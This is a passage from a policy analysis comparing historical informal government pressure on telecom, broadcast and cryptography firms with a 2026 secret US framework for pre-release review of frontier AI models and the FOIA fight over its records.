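| Pentagon designation of Anthropic | Yes | Retaliation, or misuse of the designation law | Deference on national security |
| Ordinary published regulation | Yes | No authority, poor reasoning or faulty procedure | Usually the strength of the government's case |

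The Pentagon dispute shows how much easier it is for a company to challenge a penalty in court when the penalty is in writing. Judge Lin could compare the designation with the statute behind it, and she found that the statute did not authorize "sweeping penalties" over the company's criticism (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The D.C. Circuit disagreed about a parallel designation, but it also had a signed decision and a statute to examine.

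An official with doubtful legal authority therefore has a good reason to ask before ordering. If the lab agrees, a court will probably never consider whether the official could have ordered the delay. Officials can also use an order to obtain an informal promise. In the letter that partly lifted the export controls, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on releases but did not elaborate, as Axios noted. Courts could have reviewed the controls to a limited extent, but it is hard to see how anyone would challenge that commitment in court.

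If a lab refuses an informal request, officials who want to stop the release must issue an order. The lab can challenge that order in court, but it may have to withdraw its model while it waits for a ruling.

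## What happened when telecom and broadcast companies were pressed?

American officials have asked broadcasters and phone companies for informal cooperation for decades, so the outcomes of some of these arrangements are known. In five well-known cases, officials wanted tamer television, action against a late-night comedian, networks free of Chinese equipment, security promises from foreign-owned carriers and access to customers' calls. Most of the companies cooperated at first.

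### The family viewing hour

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides whether to grant and renew television stations' licenses, but a federal statute forbids it to censor programs. Its officials have sometimes gotten around that limit through "raised eyebrow" regulation, in which they express displeasure and let stations worry about their next renewal.

In 1974, committees in both houses of Congress pressed the FCC to act on televised violence and obscenity. The agency's staff suggested several formal steps, including a proposed rule. The chairman, Richard Wiley, thought many of them would conflict with the First Amendment and the ban on censorship, so he lobbied the networks instead. Sneed (1979), in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc.*, counts five meetings, three speeches and several phone calls between October 1974 and April 1975.

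In the first speech, Wiley warned broadcasters that if self-regulation failed, government action might follow "whether you like it or whether I like it". He later told the heads of ABC, CBS and NBC that adding questions about sex and violence to license renewal forms might encourage compliance. The president of CBS wanted an industry-wide solution, and Wiley endorsed the idea. When a citizens' group asked to observe the negotiations, Wiley refused.

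In April 1975 the National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade group, announced the family viewing policy. Stations following its code would not air programs unsuitable for families during the first hour of network prime time or the hour before it.

Writers, directors and actors sued the FCC, along with the producer of *All in the Family*, a comedy that CBS had moved out of the family period. They also sued the networks, which did not sue the FCC themselves. Most of the plaintiffs added an antitrust claim.

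In November 1976, a federal judge in Los Angeles ruled for the plaintiffs in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (Ferguson, 1976). He found that the FCC had pressured the networks into adopting the family hour, a policy they did not want. He held that the FCC's threats violated the First Amendment and that it had evaded the public procedure for making a rule. But he did not abolish the family hour, because each station was free to keep it. He also held that the networks could owe damages for letting the government's judgment replace their own, while the FCC was immune.

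The Ninth Circuit vacated the ruling in 1979 without deciding whether Wiley had acted lawfully. Judge Joseph Sneed wrote that the FCC should consider the complaints first because of its expertise. He accepted that informal pressure raised serious legal issues but called it "commonplace in the administrative context". Ferguson had thought it unfair to let the agency decide a factual dispute about its own conduct. In 1983 the FCC concluded that Wiley had done nothing improper.

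The networks had abandoned the policy by then. Raised-eyebrow regulation survived because no higher court had ruled against it.

### Jimmy Kimmel and ABC's licenses

In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, was much blunter than Wiley had been. Jimmy Kimmel, who hosts a late-night show on ABC, had criticized how President Trump and his supporters reacted to the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. On 17 September Carr said on a podcast, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." He said companies could take action on Kimmel or the FCC would have more work to do.

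ABC suspended the show within hours. Nexstar, which owned many local ABC stations and needed FCC approval for a $6.2 billion merger, also stopped carrying it. ABC lifted the suspension five days later.

The conflict resumed in April 2026, after Kimmel joked about the First Lady. On 27 April, Trump demanded that ABC fire him. The next day, the FCC ordered the eight stations ABC owns to apply for license renewal within 30 days, although their licenses were due to expire between 2028 and 2031. ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes Carr as saying that the agency had probably not used this tool for 50 or 60 years. He added, "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should."

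The FCC, however, said the review was part of its investigation into whether the diversity policies of Disney, ABC's owner, amounted to unlawful discrimination. It argued in court that an injunction would "hobble" that work, according to MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*. ABC replied that it had cooperated, handing over more than 13,000 pages in two FCC investigations.

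The pressure affected what ABC broadcast. No candidate for office appeared on the talk show *The View* between February 2026, when the FCC began asking about a Senate candidate's appearance on it, and the complaint in August. ABC attributed this partly to the FCC's actions. In July, fearing retaliation, ABC streamed a presidential address online that it would not ordinarily have carried. ABC had a legal interest in describing such effects, but it is also embarrassing for a news organization to admit that a regulator influenced its choice of guests.

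Disney sued in August. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the early review because it was probably retaliation for protected speech. She relied heavily on public statements, including Trump's eleven calls over two years for the FCC to take away ABC's licenses, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). The review itself was enough to deter an ordinary broadcaster from speaking, so ABC did not have to wait until it lost a license.

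Judge AliKhan blocked the FCC's early license review for ABC but refused to bar the agency from "any actions, formal or informal" meant to coerce the network's editorial decisions. ABC had not specified what other threats it expected (Kunzelman and Bedayn, *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*). Her order therefore left FCC Chairman Carr free to apply informal pressure. Carr said the FCC would appeal (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*).

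Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, said the ruling exposed the agency as a "paper tiger" whose threats fail when companies challenge them (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). That fairly describes the FCC's performance in court, but its threats had already changed ABC's programming for months.

Gomez had a stronger point in April, when she warned in a statement the FCC released that capitulation would not protect media companies. Disney had agreed in December 2024 to pay $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit against ABC News, but the settlement did not prevent the license review.

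### The call to Sprint

In 2010 the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE bid to supply a multibillion-dollar network upgrade for Sprint, then one of the largest US mobile carriers. American officials worried that China's government could use the companies' equipment to spy on calls or disrupt the network. In August, eight Republican senators wrote to the administration about a possible Huawei deal, pointing out that Sprint also supplied the Pentagon and law enforcement agencies.

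In early November, Commerce Secretary Gary Locke called Sprint's chief executive, Dan Hesse. The Wall Street Journal reported the call that week. According to press accounts, Locke raised the government's security concerns but left the decision to Sprint. Sprint excluded both Chinese companies, and in December it chose Ericsson, Samsung and Alcatel-Lucent.

In both Locke's call and the GPT-5.6 request, a senior official privately gave a security reason, no law required the company to comply, and it complied quickly. Locke did not need to threaten Sprint's government business, because the senators had already drawn attention to it. But the call may not have been Sprint's only reason for complying, since the company could have worried about losing federal customers even if Locke had never phoned.

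The call applied only to Sprint and gave Huawei and ZTE no order to challenge. Small rural carriers kept buying Huawei equipment because it was cheap. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee publicly urged American companies to use other suppliers, but that was also only advice.

Officials got firmer terms in 2013, when the Japanese company SoftBank needed the government's approval to buy control of Sprint. The two companies signed a security agreement that gave officials a say over some network equipment and let them require the removal of Huawei equipment from Clearwire, a carrier that Sprint was acquiring.

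Congress then replaced persuasion with general rules:

- a 2018 defense law barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, and from contracting with companies that used it in important parts of their systems;
- the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2020 barred carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on equipment that the FCC listed as a security risk;
- the Secure Equipment Act of 2021 told the FCC to stop approving new equipment on that list.

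The 2020 act also created a program to pay small carriers to replace existing equipment. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the approved costs came to almost $5 billion, and lawmakers did not cover the difference until December 2024. A commerce secretary could persuade Sprint to choose another supplier, but paying hundreds of rural carriers to rebuild their networks required money from Congress.

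The laws also gave Huawei something to challenge in court. It sued over the 2018 purchasing ban, arguing that Congress had unconstitutionally singled it out for punishment. A federal court in Texas ruled against it in 2020, but the judge publicly explained why, and Huawei could not have obtained such an explanation if officials had only made a phone call.

### Team Telecom

A foreign-owned company needs permission from the FCC to carry calls between the United States and other countries. In 1997 the FCC opened the market to more foreign companies and said it would defer to the executive branch on national security and law enforcement. An informal group from the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments, known as Team Telecom, later began reviewing these applications.

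No statute created Team Telecom or set deadlines for it. When it asked the FCC to wait, the FCC normally put a company's license application on hold. Team Telecom then sent the company questions about its owners, equipment and handling of customer data, and often asked it to sign a security agreement. The company could refuse to sign, but it would probably remain without a license.

Companies complained that reviews could last many months, sometimes more than a year, and that they could not find out why. Michael O'Rielly, a Republican FCC commissioner, compared the process to a black hole. In an extreme example, the American subsidiary of China Mobile applied in 2011. The executive branch did not recommend rejecting the application until 2018, and the FCC rejected it in 2019. By then, the delay had kept China Mobile out of the market for almost eight years.

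The informal process also provided weak oversight of companies after approving them. A bipartisan Senate investigation reported in June 2020 that Team Telecom was understaffed and had done little to check whether Chinese state-owned carriers kept their promises. It had made only two site visits to China Telecom's American subsidiary since the company signed a security agreement in 2007.

On 4 April 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13913, which gave the group a formal name and made the attorney general its chair, with the secretaries of defense and homeland security as the other members. The committee has 120 days for an initial review and another 90 days if the application needs a closer look. It can also review existing licenses and recommend that the FCC revoke them. The FCC adopted matching rules that autumn and later standardized the questions for applicants.

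A company can still wait longer than 210 days, because the first 120 days begin only once the chair decides that the applicant has completely answered the committee's questions. But the company now knows who is reviewing its application and when the formal review begins.

Within a week of the order, executive agencies used their new powers to recommend that the FCC revoke China Telecom's authorization. The FCC did so in October 2021 after giving the company a chance to respond in writing, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 2022. The order thus offered companies more predictable treatment but also made it easier for the government to remove them from the market.

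Team Telecom still depends on an executive order and FCC rules, and no statute requires the committee to exist. A future president could change the order without Congress.

### Surveillance after September 2001

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect some international communications and large quantities of phone records without court orders. The agency needed help from telephone companies. According to a 2007 Senate Intelligence Committee report, the government gave the companies letters saying that the president had authorized the work and, in almost all cases, that the attorney general had found it lawful. A company with such a letter had more to rely on than OpenAI had in June 2026, but it did not have a court order.

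Qwest, a phone company based in Denver, refused the NSA's request. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, asked whether the NSA had a warrant or other legal process. His lawyer later said that Nacchio learned there was none and concluded that the request would violate federal privacy law. In May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA had warned Qwest it might lose future classified work if it refused, and that the agency had declined to take the request to the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance.

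It is unclear whether the government punished Qwest. In court papers unsealed in 2007, Nacchio claimed that the NSA had withheld a contract after he rejected an earlier request in February 2001. He was fighting an insider trading conviction at the time and wanted to show that he had expected government contracts when he sold his shares. No court found that the NSA had retaliated.

The New York Times revealed part of the program in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Customers soon sued the phone companies. The plaintiffs in *Hepting v. AT&T* relied on evidence from Mark Klein, a retired technician who said AT&T had sent copies of internet traffic to a secret room in San Francisco. In July 2006, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, and courts consolidated about 40 related lawsuits in California.

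Some of the privacy laws involved set minimum damages of $1,000 for each injured customer. If 10 million customers had won that amount, the companies would have owed $10 billion. The president's assurance that the program was lawful might not have protected them.

In July 2008, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which gave phone companies immunity from lawsuits over helping with government surveillance. Judges had to dismiss a lawsuit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a qualifying written request or had not helped at all. The certification could remain secret, so customers might never learn whether their phone company had helped. The trial judge dismissed the cases against the companies in 2009, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in 2011.

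The same act let the government issue binding directives for surveillance of foreigners abroad under procedures that the intelligence court approved. A company could challenge a directive in that court, and was entitled to payment and legal protection if it complied. In 2007, Yahoo refused to comply under a temporary version of this system, and the government sought a fine of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost its challenge the following year, but it could argue before judges and knew the penalty for further refusal, while Qwest had to guess what refusing would lead to.

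### What made the arrangements last?

| Arrangement | Main leverage | How long the informal arrangement lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family viewing hour | FCC license renewals | About two years | Court ruling, later vacated; networks dropped the policy |
| Kimmel's suspension | FCC licenses and merger approval | Five days | Early license review, blocked in November 2026 |
| Avoiding Huawei and ZTE | Federal contracts | About eight years before the main purchasing ban | Statutes from 2018 to 2021 |
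| Team Telecom | FCC permission to operate | More than 20 years | Executive order and FCC rules in 2020 |
| NSA cooperation | Presidential assurances, patriotism and contracts | About five years | Court supervision, then immunity and binding directives in 2008 |

Team Telecom lasted longest because an applicant that did not cooperate remained without a license, so officials did not have to threaten it. Locke and the NSA lacked this leverage because neither the Commerce Department nor the NSA controlled the FCC licenses that Sprint and the phone companies held.

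Licensing power did not guarantee that an informal arrangement would last, however. The FCC had power over broadcasters in 1975, but the family hour still collapsed within about two years. Writers and producers had lost money and creative freedom, and they knew whom to sue. Team Telecom's applicants had a reason not to sue, because they needed approval from the people they would have been suing.

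These cases are also easier to study because each became public. An informal arrangement that satisfied everyone involved might have lasted longer and left little evidence.

When officials could legally impose what they wanted, they or Congress often did so later. Congress could ban Chinese equipment and authorize surveillance directives, and the president could set deadlines for Team Telecom. But Wiley had used informal pressure to get the family hour partly because a rule would have raised constitutional problems. Carr faced the same problems when he turned a threat into a formal license review.

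No agency licenses frontier models the way the FCC licenses stations. A White House office that asks a lab to wait is therefore in a position closer to Locke's than to Team Telecom's. But if the lab refuses, the Commerce Department can send it an "is informed" letter, as it did with Anthropic. Locke had no comparable way to stop Sprint from buying Huawei equipment.

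## What does the history of encryption show?

In 1981 a committee made up mostly of American academics agreed that researchers could send papers on cryptography, the science of codes, to the NSA before publishing them. This arrangement is the closest precedent for the voluntary framework. The NSA was worried about what private experts were about to release, and its legal power to stop them was doubtful, so it asked to see their work first.

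### Warnings and secrecy orders

Until the 1970s the NSA had cryptography largely to itself. It broke foreign codes and protected American ones, and it feared that open research would make both jobs harder. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle proposed a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical method.

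Research groups at MIT and Stanford planned to present papers at a 1977 conference run by the IEEE, an engineering society. Before the conference, Joseph Meyer wrote to the society, warning that speakers might face prosecution under the arms export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that Meyer gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. MIT's scientists stopped mailing out their paper while lawyers reviewed it. Stanford's lawyers told a graduate student that the university might not pay to defend him, so his adviser presented his work, according to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984). The conference went ahead and the government took no action. The NSA disowned the letter, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

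The next warning was an official order. In 1978 the Patent Office told George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, that he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed an encryption device he had invented. The order included no reason, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order covering a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, officials lifted both orders within months.

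The NSA's legal position was weak. In a May 1978 memo, the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that the arms export rules were unconstitutional to the extent that they restrained private scientists from disclosing their ideas. But the memo did not bind other officials, and a researcher could not be sure that prosecutors would follow it.

Research grants also gave the NSA leverage. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, had agreed to let the NSA review cryptography proposals. In August 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it could not fund part of his work, and the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, phoned to offer NSA money instead. Adleman feared that the NSA would then classify his results. After the White House intervened, both agencies continued to fund cryptography. The foundation approved Adleman's grant on the condition that he hold back potentially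 classifiable results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them.

### Voluntary review of papers

Inman had warned in a 1979 speech that the NSA would ask Congress for power to limit publication unless it found another solution. At his request, a national association of universities and colleges set up the nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because members without security clearances could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. The group also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

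Under the plan, the NSA would consult professional societies about which research areas to cover and then invite authors to send it their papers when submitting them to journals. It would reply promptly and explain any proposed cuts or delays "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the result, and according to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the NSA could too.

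Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent, arguing that voluntary review could lead to compulsory review and that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge useful for real codes. An advisory panel to the National Science Foundation called the scheme "unnecessary, unprecedented" and harmful to American research. The American Mathematical Society publicized the NSA's invitations without endorsing them. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) encouraged its authors to submit papers but did not check whether they had.

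By late 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which the authors and the agency resolved. Landau counts 35 papers and says the agency suggested "minor changes" in two.

Pierce, however, wrote in 1984 that the scheme had failed, quoting a 1982 book that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The counts suggest otherwise, since Wallerstein put the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 papers was about half a year's output or more. But participation was easy for some authors because MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

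The experiment was supposed to last two years but was still running more than a decade later. A panel convened by ACM (1994) reported that the NSA had made few requests, that some authors had agreed not to publish, and that research had suffered no long-term chilling effect. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) said much the same, but it cited the ACM report. Neither report could count researchers who had avoided the subject. Pierce mentions one who turned down a federal grant because he feared NSA control.

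The scheme became less important as the field grew. In 1982 a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, published nearly all the open work. By the mid-1990s there were many more researchers, they could share papers online, and companies were selling products based on their ideas. The NSA had foreseen part of this problem, worrying that a "blockbuster" paper would slip past a voluntary system as the field grew.

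Officials also kept making legal threats elsewhere. In August 1982, government departments invoked the arms export rules to get more than a hundred unclassified papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone for the mass market. The Justice Department feared that such phones would make wiretaps useless, and on 16 April 1993 the White House proposed a voluntary alternative, an encryption chip called Clipper. The NSA had designed it and kept its algorithm secret. AT&T agreed to use the chip in its phone.

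Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split between two agencies. When two phones connected, they agreed on a temporary key for the call. Each chip then encrypted the temporary key with its permanent one and transmitted the result in a data field. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves of the permanent key, decrypt the temporary key, and listen to the call.

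Nobody had to use Clipper, but the government gave companies two reasons to adopt it. Federal agencies could require it in the phones they bought, and manufacturers could export it to most countries, whereas exporting other strong encryption usually required a license that was hard to get. The Commerce Department approved Clipper as a federal standard in February 1994, although almost all the written comments it had received were against it. The computer industry considered the design expensive and unnecessary, and foreign customers had reason to avoid a product whose keys the US government held.

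Later in 1994 Matthew Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's laboratories, found a way to defeat the wiretap feature. A receiving chip checked the data field only with a 16-bit checksum, a short number that should match the rest of the field, so a random fake had a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of passing. Blaze's computer needed about 42 minutes on average to find a fake that worked, which was too slow for a phone call but practical for email. A sender who used one would still get the NSA's strong encryption, but the police would recover the wrong key.

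The flaw Blaze found was embarrassing, but Clipper's more basic problem was that criminals who knew about the wiretap feature and law-abiding customers who disliked it could buy another product. AT&T sold few Clipper phones outside the government, and by 1996 the administration had stopped promoting the chip. The Pentagon did specify 750,000 encryption cards using the same secret algorithm for its own messaging system, but that did not persuade private customers. The government formally withdrew the standard in 2015.

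### Export licenses as leverage at home

American companies could sell strong encryption inside the United States without a license. But until late 1996, they generally needed the State Department's permission to export products with keys longer than 40 bits, and the NSA advised on those decisions. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found such a key in about eight days using other people's idle computers.

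Software companies wanted to sell the same product everywhere because separate versions cost more, and an American customer writing to a colleague abroad might get only the weaker protection. Export rules therefore influenced products sold in the United States too. In 1995 officials proposed faster licensing for software with keys of up to 64 bits if it stored a spare key that investigators could obtain. Going from 40 to 64 bits would have multiplied the number of possible keys by about 17 million.

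Lotus accepted a similar bargain in 1996. The export version of its Notes software used a 64-bit key but gave the NSA 24 of the bits in a form only the agency could read. That left the agency 40 bits to search, while other eavesdroppers had to search all 64.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop products with spare keys for investigators, and officials reviewed their progress every six months. No law required spare keys in American software, but the government could require companies to make progress on them before selling abroad. In 2026 Commerce used the same kind of export power against Anthropic.

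The government largely gave up this leverage in January 2000, when new rules let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. A major reason was that American controls increasingly sent customers to foreign companies. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American software companies also lobbied hard, and more than half the members of the House co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The 56-bit limit had also lost credibility in 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

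Lawsuits such as *Bernstein* added pressure, but that case concerned the publication of source code. The 2000 rules also relaxed controls on finished commercial products, a broader change that foreign competition and lobbying probably explain better.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of the attackers had used but could not unlock it. Apple gave investigators technical advice and data from its servers, but would not write software to remove the phone's limits on guessing the passcode. It argued that such software would endanger other customers' phones.

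On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, objected in a public letter, and the company asked her to withdraw the order. Two weeks later another magistrate judge, in Brooklyn, refused to order Apple to unlock a phone in a drug case, holding that the 1789 law did not give him that power.

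The day before the California hearing, the government asked for a postponement because someone had offered a way into the phone. The method worked, and on 28 March prosecutors dropped their request. No appeals court decided whether Apple had to help. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI's technical unit had begun asking outside companies for help only shortly before prosecutors went to court, and that one of them was already close to a solution.

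Apple could resist safely because prosecutors had to seek an order from a judge, who heard the company's objections before any enforcement. Apple kept selling iPhones throughout the dispute. By contrast, Anthropic had only hours to stop serving Fable after Commerce's June order, before any court considered the matter.

### The British notice to Apple

Britain has a statute for such demands, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It lets ministers issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The company generally cannot disclose the notice.

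In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave Apple a notice covering encrypted iCloud data worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. The Washington Post revealed the notice in February. Apple then stopped offering British users Advanced Data Protection, a setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on a customer's devices. British customers already using the setting would have to turn it off, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

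Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance cases. The government wanted to keep even "the bare details of the case" secret, but the judges, Singh and Johnson (2025), refused and named the parties in April 2025.

American officials also pressed Britain privately. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported a second notice, limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed another in July 2026.

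Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) quote a letter to the tribunal from two members of Congress, who wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general but barred it from discussing the matter in more detail with Congress. In February 2026 the ICO, Britain's information regulator, had ruled that the Home Office could refuse to confirm or deny that it held information about the notice (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

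On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the judges rejected the claim that confirmation would harm national security, because adversaries could already find the information elsewhere. The notice's contents remain secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

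A government can thus use a statutory power as secretly as it can make an informal request. For almost two years, the British public knew about the notice mainly from leaks and Apple's withdrawal of a product. The statute did give a tribunal the power to demand the notice and reject the government's arguments for secrecy. But this required a company willing to sue twice, and the government can still withdraw or settle a case to avoid revealing more.

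### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

The paper review scheme offered researchers more protection than labs are known to have under the voluntary framework.

| Feature | Review of papers, from 1981 | Review of frontier models, from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Research areas chosen after consulting professional societies | Models above a classified threshold |
| Timing | At the same time as journal review | Up to 30 days, before other trusted partners get the model |
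| Reasons for objections | Promised where feasible | No published requirement |
| Appeal | Advisory panel of five | None published |
| Terms | Published | Disclosed only to participating companies |

Waiting also costs an AI lab more than it cost a cryptographer. A journal usually took months to review a paper, so the NSA could read it during that time without delaying publication. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 for about 12 days, it had a finished product and customers ready to pay for it.

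Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography had few researchers, a single agency with deep expertise, and few papers that caused trouble. Frontier AI fits the first condition even better. A mathematician in 1977 could make a breakthrough with pencil and paper, but training a frontier model takes so much computing power that only a few companies can do it, and officials can reach all the American ones in an afternoon.

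The government only partly meets the second condition, since the NSA understands hacking but no agency has comparable expertise in everything a frontier model can do. Frontier AI clearly fails the third, because any new frontier model may be able to help hackers, whereas the NSA raised security concerns about only two of 46 papers. Reviewers who object to nearly every release will find it harder to keep participants' goodwill.

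Voluntary restraint is also less effective when outsiders don't take part. Pierce describes an American press censorship scheme in the First World War that failed because newspapers outside it printed the censored information. A Second World War scheme, which had a narrow code listing the military facts to withhold, generally worked. The AI framework leaves out open-weight models and does not bind developers in China. When an American lab delays a release, a user who can download a comparable model elsewhere gains little protection and loses little access.

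How much the leak matters depends on the purpose of the delay. Officials in the 1990s wanted to keep strong encryption from foreign users indefinitely, and foreign products defeated that aim. If a lab delays a model for two weeks so that engineers can fix software flaws the model has found, the delay can work even if a rival releases a similar model two months later. The delay is much less useful if the rival's model is already available.

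## Who can check requests made in private?

On 3 August 2026 a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The executive order of 2 June had classified only the benchmarks and the threshold for a covered model, so policymakers expected to read the rest. The official said that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

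### What officials withheld, and from whom

The next day the White House went over the framework with invited companies and told them it would not publish the text. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. Forlini's sources also mentioned some smaller companies, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes smaller and open-source developers as largely excluded. *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports that officials also told the companies they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

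The White House withheld the framework's text, its thresholds, the names of participating companies and trusted partners, and its legal basis, but some of the contents leaked within hours. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model is a closed-source system with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define either term. During the government's review, a lab must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review, so no single office is responsible for the result.

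The White House had still not published the framework by early December.

### The lawsuit for the documents

A lab that sued over an informal request would probably struggle to show that officials had made a decision a court could review, and no lab is known to have sued. The main court case about the framework is a suit for documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone the right to obtain federal agency records unless an exemption applies.

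Protect Democracy, a nonpartisan nonprofit, asked four agencies on 7 August for records of the framework's text, participants and legal authority. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September, asked a federal court in Washington to order the records released by the end of September. The group argued that labs were releasing new models every few weeks, so officials would apply the rules several more times before a slow answer arrived.

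OSTP sent 132 pages in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that OSTP had redacted nearly everything except the involvement of its director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein. Protect Democracy narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government that month. On 30 October, ONCD answered for all four agencies and refused to release any of the 30 records it had found.

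The refusal was still informative, because the government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes three kinds of record:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government offered as its record on legal authority;
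- 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The earliest of the 28 messages dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6. The list does not name the lab or the model, and the message could instead concern Mythos 5, which Commerce let approved organizations use again on 26 June. Either way, officials were clearing customers in writing more than a month before the framework existed. That supports Altman's account of customer-by-customer approval. It is also in some tension with the White House's July statement that labs needed no permission, although that statement was about releasing models, not giving individual customers access.

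The government's legal grounds for withholding the framework vary in strength. It relied partly on the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified material, but an official had implied in August that the text was unclassified. Officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, under extra conditions, so the two positions may not conflict. But a judge could reasonably ask when and why officials classified the text.

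Another exemption protects internal advice and drafts, so it fits the draft order better than a final policy that officials already apply. In 2013 Ellen Huvelle, a federal judge in Washington, ordered the release of a presidential directive on global development and criticized governing by "secret law". But that directive was unclassified, so her reasoning would help Protect Democracy only if the group also defeated the national security claim.

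The government also cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields information about cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. Rules the government wrote for itself fit that description poorly. The claim that partner names come from labs' confidential customer lists is more convincing.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these claims by 6 November. Protect Democracy had waited 84 days for the refusal, which is quick by current standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal 2025, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. But the wait was still more than six times as long as the limit on GPT-5.6.

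### Congress and inspectors general

Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, the day the White House announced that the framework was complete. They asked about the administration's unpredictable treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI and its standards for judging a model's risk, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office. One signer, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Two months later, Democrats were still pressing for the framework's text, Gold reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

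Officials can ignore a letter from members of the minority party more easily than a question at a hearing. At a hearing in July, lawmakers questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, and learned how the department had handled the Anthropic letter. The Center for American Progress wants hearings on the Anthropic order and the GPT-5.6 request, in the next Congress if necessary. Democrats won both chambers in November and will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027.

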